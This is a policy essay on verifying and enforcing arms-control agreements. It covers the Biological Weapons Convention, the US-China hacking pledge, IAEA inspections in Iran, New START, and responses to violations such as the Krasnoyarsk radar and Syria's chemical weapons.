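The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the administration had taken no further action by early December. He expects AI to help with tasks such as scanning public information for signs of secret programmes, but no expert he knows of thinks it could verify the ban by itself. He values the speech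 mainly as a political signal from a country that had long resisted such proposals. In a November 2025 policy paper, China endorsed a binding protocol with verification, CBW Events reported.

The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that the older approach to inspection, with its lists of dangerous germs and visits to facilities, is increasingly inadequate because biotechnology and AI have widened the range of possible threats.

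### Has the convention kept biological weapons rare?

Guthrie argues that the convention has played a major part in preventing the widely feared spread of biological weapons. Few countries are known to have had programmes since 1975, and none openly claims to have one now. But armies may have avoided these weapons mainly because they are hard to control and because countries with nuclear weapons did not need them. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons supports this explanation, since it came before the convention.

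Secrecy is better evidence that the ban has some effect. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid their programmes, although Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, so it was not yet a full member. To hide a programme, a government needs cover stories and separate organisations. It can train few soldiers to use the weapon and cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. Some of these difficulties would exist without a treaty, because governments also hide legal weapons. The ban adds the risk of a public accusation that other members have already agreed would be justified.

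A ban without inspections may be enough to stop a government with a weak interest in biological weapons. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which was willing to spend heavily on both the weapons and secrecy. An unverified ban therefore probably works best on the countries that others worry about least. It gives false comfort if governments treat a rival's signature as evidence of compliance.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

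The US-China pledge dealt with a narrower problem. For years, hackers linked to the Chinese state had stolen designs, business plans and negotiating positions from American companies. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced many of these thefts to a unit of the Chinese army, and in 2014 the United States indicted five of its officers. China denied the accusations, and the United States could not bring the officers to trial.

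In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. In late August, American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies, weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime, but no means of verification.

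The pledge still permitted spying for national security. Chinese hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and the pledge would not have forbidden that. As with biological weapons, a violation depended on purpose. The pledge allowed a hacker to steal a jet engine design for the air force but not for an airliner manufacturer, and the two break-ins might look identical.

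Some monitoring was still possible, because thefts left evidence on the victims' own computers. American companies hired security firms, which linked break-ins to known groups by the attackers' software, servers and working habits. Nobody had to enter China, so the transparency-security trade-off hardly arose. This is the main attraction of Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that countries limit behaviour when they cannot inspect what each side possesses.

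### Why did the intrusions fall?

The security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Their successful break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The US director of national intelligence told Congress in 2017 that Chinese hacking of American companies continued, but at significantly lower volumes than before the pledge.

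FireEye's figures don't show that the pledge caused the fall in break-ins, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Break-ins also fell in 25 other countries that the pledge did not cover. Both facts suggest that something was changing inside China. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to earn extra money by stealing for companies. American indictments and public exposure may also have contributed to the fall before September 2015.

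Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it discovered, and responsibility for much of the hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency with more skilled operators. American prosecutors later described one such campaign, in which a group known as APT10 broke into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses and used that access to reach their customers. The campaign began in about 2014 and continued throughout the period when FireEye's count was falling.

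There were also early signs of cheating. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. The hackers may not yet have been told to stop, and the attempts don't show who would have received the data. Still, the evidence fits a real reduction in easily detected, large-scale theft better than full compliance.

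Without the pledge, break-ins would probably still have fallen, though perhaps by less or for a shorter time, and the United States would probably have imposed sanctions that autumn. The effect of the pledge is therefore hard to separate from that of the threat of sanctions that produced it. China had a reason to restrain its hackers for as long as it believed it would otherwise face sanctions.

### The relapse

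By 2018 American officials were saying openly that the restraint had ended. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the United States indicted two alleged members of APT10 and accused the group of stealing from more than 45 technology companies over more than a decade.

Many commentators blamed the trade war for China's renewed hacking. Once the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, China had less good will to protect and less to fear from further penalties. In the repeated game, China now had less to lose if cooperation collapsed, so the same chance of detection deterred it less. But the tariffs can't be the whole explanation, because the US trade representative had already accused China of continued hacking when he proposed them in March. China had also finished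 reorganising its intelligence services by then, and if the reorganisation had caused much of the earlier pause, hacking would have picked up again afterwards with or without a trade war.

Critics can fairly say that China avoided sanctions in 2015 by making a promise it did not keep. How strong this criticism is depends on how much hacking the sanctions would have prevented, which nobody knows. Under the pledge, the United States could still monitor its own networks and keep all its defences, so there was less room for a false sense of security than under the biological weapons ban. Companies that relaxed their security because of the pledge would have made the same mistake as governments that neglected biodefence in the 1970s.

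The pledge did establish a rule. China had never before accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for profit. It made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and the G20 group of large economies adopted the rule the next month. So when the United States announced the APT10 charges, Britain could accuse China of breaking its commitments to Britain and the G20. These commitments made it easier for other countries to join the accusation, but they did not end the hacking. In 2021 the United States and its allies accused hackers working for the same ministry of breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world.

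## What is left when inspectors lose access?

A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a site, but they still depend on the host government to let them in. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the IAEA says Iran cannot suspend that duty under any circumstances. But inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, when New START had more than three years left. In both cases, other governments had to rely on old records, satellites and intelligence.

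### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suitable for reactor fuel, and to keep only about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

Inspectors already visited Iran's declared nuclear plants under the NPT. The JCPOA also let them monitor the supplies that a secret plant would need. They tracked the raw material, uranium ore concentrate, and watched the workshops that made rotors and bellows, the main moving parts of enrichment centrifuges. Instruments at the enrichment plants continuously measured the level of enrichment. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to undeclared places.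 It also had to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one.

To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would therefore have needed to hide a uranium source and a centrifuge factory as well as an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this extra monitoring at €10.4 million a year.

Critics objected that Iran could delay a visit to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days. That is long enough to remove equipment but probably not every trace of uranium. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) recounts that inspectors took samples at three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020 and found signs of nuclear work abandoned in the early 2000s. The criticism is stronger for weapons research that uses no nuclear material, such as computer modelling.

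### How access shrank before the strikes

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran kept admitting inspectors on the agreed terms for another year, then began to drop its commitments one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the rest, including the Additional Protocol. At first it let the IAEA's cameras keep recording but kept the recordings itself. In June 2022 it removed the equipment installed for the deal.

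Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants under the NPT. They counted more than 20,000 installed centrifuges and measured the uranium as it accumulated. By June 2025 Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times the JCPOA limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. The reduced inspections could show other governments how fast the known programme was growing, but inspectors could no longer tell whether Iran was also making centrifuges for a secret plant.

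On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. In 2021 Iran had stopped applying a rule that would have required it to report the plant as soon as it decided to build it. The IAEA arranged to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day.

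### A partial return, then almost nothing

The IAEA stopped inspections in Iran when the bombing began, and later withdrew its staff for their safety. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. On 2 July, after the fighting had ended, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors regained some access in late August 2025, when they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, but Iran ended that agreement in November, after the return of UN sanctions and a critical resolution by the IAEA's board. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities by late February 2026. The other was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. Iran never let inspectors into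 the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would resume after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. By November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief said in early December that the agency had no inspectors in the country.

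The IAEA still has not inspected the plant at Isfahan. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets in June 2025. Grossi has said that much of the most highly enriched uranium is probably there too.

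Bushehr is a much smaller worry because it is a power station, not an enrichment plant. Rauf notes that inspections there continued partly because Russia, which has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran, insisted on them. Iran has let inspectors in most reliably where it would lose something it wants by refusing them.

### Why a gap in knowledge is hard to close

Because inspectors cannot measure everything every day, they measure an item and then use seals, cameras and repeated visits to establish that nobody has moved or altered it since. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The record can survive a period without visits if a camera keeps running and inspectors later receive the recordings and can confirm that nobody tampered with them. If the record breaks, an old measurement shows only what was there when it was taken.

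The IAEA says it will not be able to restore the record of Iran's centrifuges. If Iran now presented 5,000 centrifuges made since 2021, inspectors could count them, but the count would not show whether Iran had made another 1,000 and hidden them. Factory accounts and purchase records might help, but those would also come from Iran.

The enriched uranium should be easier to account for because inspectors had measured almost all of it before the strikes. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and the agency still has its count of the tagged storage cylinders. If Iran presented every cylinder to inspectors and the contents matched the earlier measurements, most of the doubt about that material would disappear. They would still not know whether Iran had enriched other uranium in the meantime.

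If some of the uranium were missing, inspectors might never learn why. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, says all the uranium enriched to 60 per cent could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. Each would then hold about 28 kilograms of uranium, including roughly 16.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Two missing cylinders would exceed the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb.

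The bombing makes a shortage hard to interpret. Some cylinders may lie under rubble, and others may have burst and scattered their contents. If inspectors recovered nine-tenths of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the missing tenth would contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235. If Iran said the attacks had destroyed it, inspectors would have to check that claim by searching contaminated debris that may also contain unexploded bombs.

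Satellite images help only a little. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at the bombed enrichment plants, but without access it could not confirm the purpose. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or protecting the entrance from another attack.

None of this establishes that Iran is building a bomb. Before the strikes, the IAEA had found no credible sign of a current, organised weapons programme. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage to its plants. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA says it cannot confirm that all of Iran's declared material has stayed in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency lacks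 the evidence to do so, which could be the case whether Iran is complying or cheating.

### Why Iran refuses, and what Western governments reply

Iran blames the loss of access on the attacks and the threat of more. It argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and that inspections would show its enemies what to bomb next. The United States sits on the IAEA's board and receives its reports. In November 2026, Iran told member states that there was no "solid guarantee" against the use of information from inspections for further attacks. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

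The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Citing Grossi, they say that nothing technical now prevents inspectors from entering the damaged sites, and that Iran must account for uranium close to weapons grade. Grossi has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, but he told Iran in February that it could not make its legal duty to cooperate conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

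Iran's fear is reasonable, and managed access would do little to ease it, because an inspector cannot verify a cylinder without learning where it is. But this fear explains Iran's refusal since June 2025 better than its 2021 decision to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which followed a dispute over sanctions. A government hiding uranium for a bomb would give the same reasons.

The two sides disagree about who should move first. Iran wants a guarantee against attack before it reveals what it has. Rauf points out that other governments could not credibly give one until inspectors had accounted for the material. The IAEA's November report proposes gradual steps towards normal inspections. The IAEA's earlier offer to meet in Tehran to examine the Isfahan plant's design could be a first step, although even the plans might reveal the plant's location.

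### New START loses its inspectors

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could have at most 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, which helped it check the other's figures.

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they continued to exchange data and notices. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to reach American bases. Russia had also invaded Ukraine by then, and Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

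Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect the same kind of sites. He presented inspection as a way for an enemy to prepare attacks, as Iran later did. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and most notices, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

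### What satellites can and cannot count

American satellites could still photograph missile silos, submarines in port, bombers and the bases of mobile missiles. A new silo field or submarine takes years to build, so the United States was unlikely to miss a large increase in launchers.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that carry four warheads each but have room for six. It could go from 400 warheads to 600 without adding a missile, and its silos would look the same from space. Inspectors used to guard against this by counting warheads. Mobile missiles are also harder to track without notices and identifying numbers, because an analyst may not know whether two photographs show two missiles or the same one twice.

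In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so an increase of just two would have been a violation. In January 2025 the US State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. The United States could no longer verify exact compliance, but it still had an estimate good enough for most military planning.

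New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but the treaty still has no replacement.

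New START no longer limits the United States or Russia, so neither can now violate it. They still want to know about each other's forces, and this may become harder. The treaty had prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or concealing its weapons from them in ways that obstructed verification, but those prohibitions ended with the treaty.

### How fast did uncertainty grow?

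The speed depended on what inspectors had been checking.

| What they checked | Last full information | How quickly it could become outdated | What satellites can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's centrifuge production | February 2021 | A little more each month | Some workshops, but not their output |
| Iran's enriched uranium | June 2025 | Within days | Vehicles and digging, but not cylinders |
| Russia's missile launchers and bombers | September 2022 | Over years | Most of them |
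| Warheads on Russia's missiles | Inspections to March 2020; data to September 2022 | Within months | Very little |

If a workshop can make 100 centrifuges a month, the number Iran might have hidden grows by up to 1,200 a year. Uncertainty about the uranium enriched to 60 per cent rose almost at once, because a few trucks could have moved the whole stock before anyone checked it again. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of this material within a month, and by the end of July 2025 it was telling Iran that its checks were overdue. By November 2026 they were more than a year late.

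In Russia's case, the United States could still make a useful estimate nearly five years after the last inspection. That estimate relied partly on secret intelligence, and no inspector has been able to check it since. It also benefited from nine years of inspections, from which American analysts had learned how Russia normally equipped and moved its missiles.

The same proportion of uncertainty also mattered more in Iran. A tenth of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent might be enough for its first bomb. A tenth more Russian warheads would add about 155 to an arsenal that could already destroy the United States, and the United States had spare warheads to respond with. By Paul Nitze's test of effective verification, the United States could therefore tolerate years of growing doubt about Russia's warheads, while a few weeks without access to Iran's uranium could be too long.

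## What happens after a violation is found?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published the article "After Detection—What?" Governments were working hard on how to detect a secret nuclear test, and Iklé thought they had neglected how they would respond to one. He argued that a country may cheat even when detection is very likely if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Roberts (2001) observes that opponents of arms control often quote the title as if the question had no answer. Iklé did offer one, though he was pessimistic about it.

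*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation study, sorts the possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might react politically. The injured country might also rebuild the military position it would have had without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He also thought injured governments would often let a violation pass to protect other policies they cared about more.

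Rebuilding the old position is a weak deterrent too. A violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The loss *L* in the deterrence condition *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*) is then zero, so a violator can expect to gain unless detection is certain. To deter violations, other countries must be ready to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé warned that this would require a "double sacrifice" from them, in higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

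### From a private complaint to an air strike

Governments have more options than Iklé's four categories suggest. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The United States raises the Krasnoyarsk radar in a joint commission, 1983 | The violator can stall |
| Exposure | The United States and Britain accuse China of commercial hacking, 2018 | Other countries may doubt the evidence or lose interest |
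| Suspension of benefits | Syria loses its vote in the chemical weapons organisation, 2021 | The violator may not value the benefits |
| Sanctions | UN sanctions on Iran return, 2025 | Other countries may keep trading |
| Matching the violation | The United States withholds New START data after Russia does, 2023 | The injured country may not want to do the same thing |
| Withdrawal | The United States leaves the INF Treaty, 2019 | It frees the violator as well |
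| Force | The United States bombs Syrian targets, 2017 and 2018 | It can start a war or destroy evidence |

Matching a violation is useless when the injured country does not want the banned weapon. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to rebuild the biological arsenal it gave up in 1969 just because Russia had kept one.

A violation of a treaty with many members may not threaten most of them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. Governments that do care have to persuade the rest, and the United States damaged its credibility in the 1980s by accusing the Soviet Union of toxin attacks in Asia on evidence that many American allies found unconvincing. Roberts adds that some governments dispute the evidence because that is easier than joining in the punishment.

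### Krasnoyarsk

The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not start taking it down until 1990. The Soviet government said it was a space-tracking station. But in an internal note from December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, acknowledged that the antenna faced inland and that this contradicted the ABM Treaty. George Washington University has published the note.

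The United States could have declared a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. It threatened to do so in 1988, but it relied mainly on the threat of refusing new nuclear arms agreements. American officials said these would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States had signed the INF Treaty the previous December despite the radar, so the threat mattered chiefly for the next agreement, on long-range weapons, which became START I.

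The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow would dismantle the radar if the United States promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. This would have restricted President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Moscow also proposed turning the site into an international space centre. American officials refused to let the radar stand but looked for a way to make its removal less humiliating. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the Soviet Union could salvage part of its investment for other uses and that the two governments could issue a joint statement on the treaty.

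In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush to dismantle the radar unconditionally. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar and that the builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. A month later Shevardnadze admitted the violation in public. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Dismantling began the following spring, and the two countries signed START I in 1991.

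The case is encouraging because the United States got a violation corrected without using force, imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty, but it was also an easy case. The radar was visible from space, and well-known American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and Paul Warnke, agreed that it broke the treaty, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as Reagan's propaganda. The radar also had little military value, and Gorbachev badly wanted a new treaty. A government that had hidden something useful, or that wanted nothing from the United States, would have had less reason to give way. Even under these conditions, the admission came six years after the complaint.

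### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its stockpile, under pressure from the United States and Syria's ally Russia.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships took them abroad for destruction in 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But its inspectors found gaps in the declaration. By May 2026, they had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had raised since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

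The Assad government had kept some of its weapons. In April 2017 it used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had also attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

When Syria joined the convention, the UN Security Council had resolved to impose measures if it failed to comply. But imposing them required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate of the joint UN and OPCW team that was identifying who had carried out the attacks, and the team closed in November.

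No country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2018 its members created their own team to identify attackers. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the Al-Lataminah attacks, and to resolve the problems with its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, the Oman Observer reported. The organisation had never punished a member this way before. Losing these rights mattered little to Assad, who was fighting a civil war with Russian support.

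The United States tried force as well. It bombed a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but a year later Syrian forces used chlorine in Douma, near Damascus. The United States then bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, and reports of chemical attacks became much rarer. The second strikes may have deterred Assad, but his army had also just recaptured the last rebel areas around the capital and had less need of chemical weapons.

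Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors tens of thousands of pages of records and took them to undeclared sites. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 places beyond the 26 that Assad declared may have had some role in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

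On 9 July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's rights, although 19 of the 26 problems were still open. The 2021 decision that suspended them had required Syria to meet every demand first. Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, explains that the members created an exception in November 2025 that let the executive council take account of progress. Restoring the rights early sets an awkward precedent for anyone who wants penalties to last until a violator has fully complied. But keeping the suspension would have punished the new government for its predecessor's concealment, and Syria must still declare and destroy whatever remains.

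In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first of its chemical munitions destroyed under international verification since 2014 (L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026). Syria destroyed a first missile in November, according to the Syrian state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The record of Syria's chemical weapons will probably never be complete. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them. After Assad fell, Israel also bombed chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from extremists. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that the air strikes had made it harder to trace what was left, and that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration.

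The 2013 deal removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that the Assad government could otherwise have used during the next decade of war. The government went on gassing people, but no later attack killed nearly as many as the one on Ghouta. The deal's supporters did harm by overstating what it had achieved. In July 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said it had got all of Syria's chemical weapons out, when inspectors had verified only the removal of what Syria had declared.

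### The sanctions that nobody could veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran foresaw a deadlock like the one over Syria. Iran wanted relief from UN sanctions, but Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. The solution, known as "snapback", was to make the Council vote on whether to continue the relief:

1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
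2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must do so.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

A country that wanted sanctions could therefore veto the relief, and a country that opposed them had nothing to veto.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*. A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions, which included an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on ballistic missiles, returned on 27 September.

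The procedure worked as designed, but a government still had to be willing to start it. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. The European governments waited until shortly before the option expired in October 2025, because snapback would end what remained of the deal and could be used only once. Iklé had predicted that governments would be reluctant to risk a larger policy to punish a violation.

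Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they could obstruct their monitoring. Russia called the restored resolutions "null and void". The resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council never approved the panel's members. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. France said Western countries could set up their own monitoring team, as the United States and its allies did for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but countries that reject the sanctions will find that evidence easier to dismiss than a UN panel's.

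Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a hawkish Washington think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments recreated the panel. Snapback has so far failed that test, and it has not restored inspectors' access to Iran's bombed sites. The UN sanctions may still make it harder for Iran to buy weapons and missile parts, but the pressure they add is hard to measure because the United States had already imposed severe sanctions.

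In September 2026 the IAEA's board also voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Snapback has expired, so any new UN penalty would again need the consent of Russia and China.

### Do violators need help or punishment?

Scholars disagree about how much punishment matters. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both former US officials, argued for what became known as the managerial view. They held that governments generally keep their treaties because they helped write them, have organised their bureaucracies around them and accept that promises bind. In their view, most breaches occur because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or the necessary changes take time, so the best response is to clarify the rule, settle the dispute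 and provide help. They added in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that members rarely use them, and that sanctions seldom work.

The destruction of declared chemical weapons supports this view. The United States missed its final deadline of April 2012 because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive and communities near the sites objected to burning them. Other members asked for progress reports and kept inspecting, and the United States finished the work in 2023. Sanctions would not have made it much faster. The managerial approach also helps protect countries from being punished over false alarms. If the United States had punished the Soviet Union for breaking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, it would probably have been acting on yield estimates that were too high because of the test site's geology.

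George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is usually high and enforcement rare, but thought this was because most treaties require little. For them, the important measure was an agreement's "depth", or how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. The 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, has an excellent compliance record, but hardly any country wanted to put them there.

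Deeper agreements need more enforcement because they can increase the gain from cheating faster than the benefit of complying. Suppose two countries each give up *q* units of a weapon. Each gains 4*q* from the other's cuts and loses *q*² from its own, because it gives up the least useful weapons first. If both cut one unit, each is better off by 3, and a country could gain another 1 by secretly keeping its weapons. If both cut two units, each is better off by 4, but a cheater could gain another 4. The benefit of the agreement rises by a third, while the gain from cheating quadruples. In the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from about 4 per cent to 11 per cent, provided that detection always ends the agreement.

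Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. In 2005, Jana von Stein showed that much of this difference arose because the countries that made the promise were already less likely to impose restrictions. High compliance may therefore reflect which countries choose to sign a treaty, and be weak evidence that the treaty changes their behavior.

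The enforcement view has its own difficulty, since a treaty's depth can only be estimated. Nobody can directly observe what countries would have done without the treaty. Enforcement also does not require an outside authority or formal penalties. The INF Treaty was clearly deep, because the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. It authorised no sanctions, but each side knew that the other could start building missiles again.

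Syria shows where each view applies, because the same country had the same legal obligations under two very different governments. Assad understood the rules and had the means to follow them, but he hid weapons in order to use them, so technical help would have been wasted on him. The new government wants to comply but lacks the means, and penalties would not help it find buried barrels. The OPCW has listed what the government needs, including protective equipment, expert staff, and training in handling dangerous materials without losing evidence. Abdulghany puts the OPCW's additional needs for this work in 2027 at about €12.3 million.

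Other countries often cannot tell at first whether a violation was deliberate, because a government that is cheating will also claim that the rules are unclear or that it needs more time. The Soviet Union made this sort of claim about its Krasnoyarsk radar. A sensible approach is to begin with questions and offers of help, set a deadline that leaves time to respond, and prepare penalties in case the answers are poor. The ozone treaty combined money for poorer countries with the threat of trade penalties.

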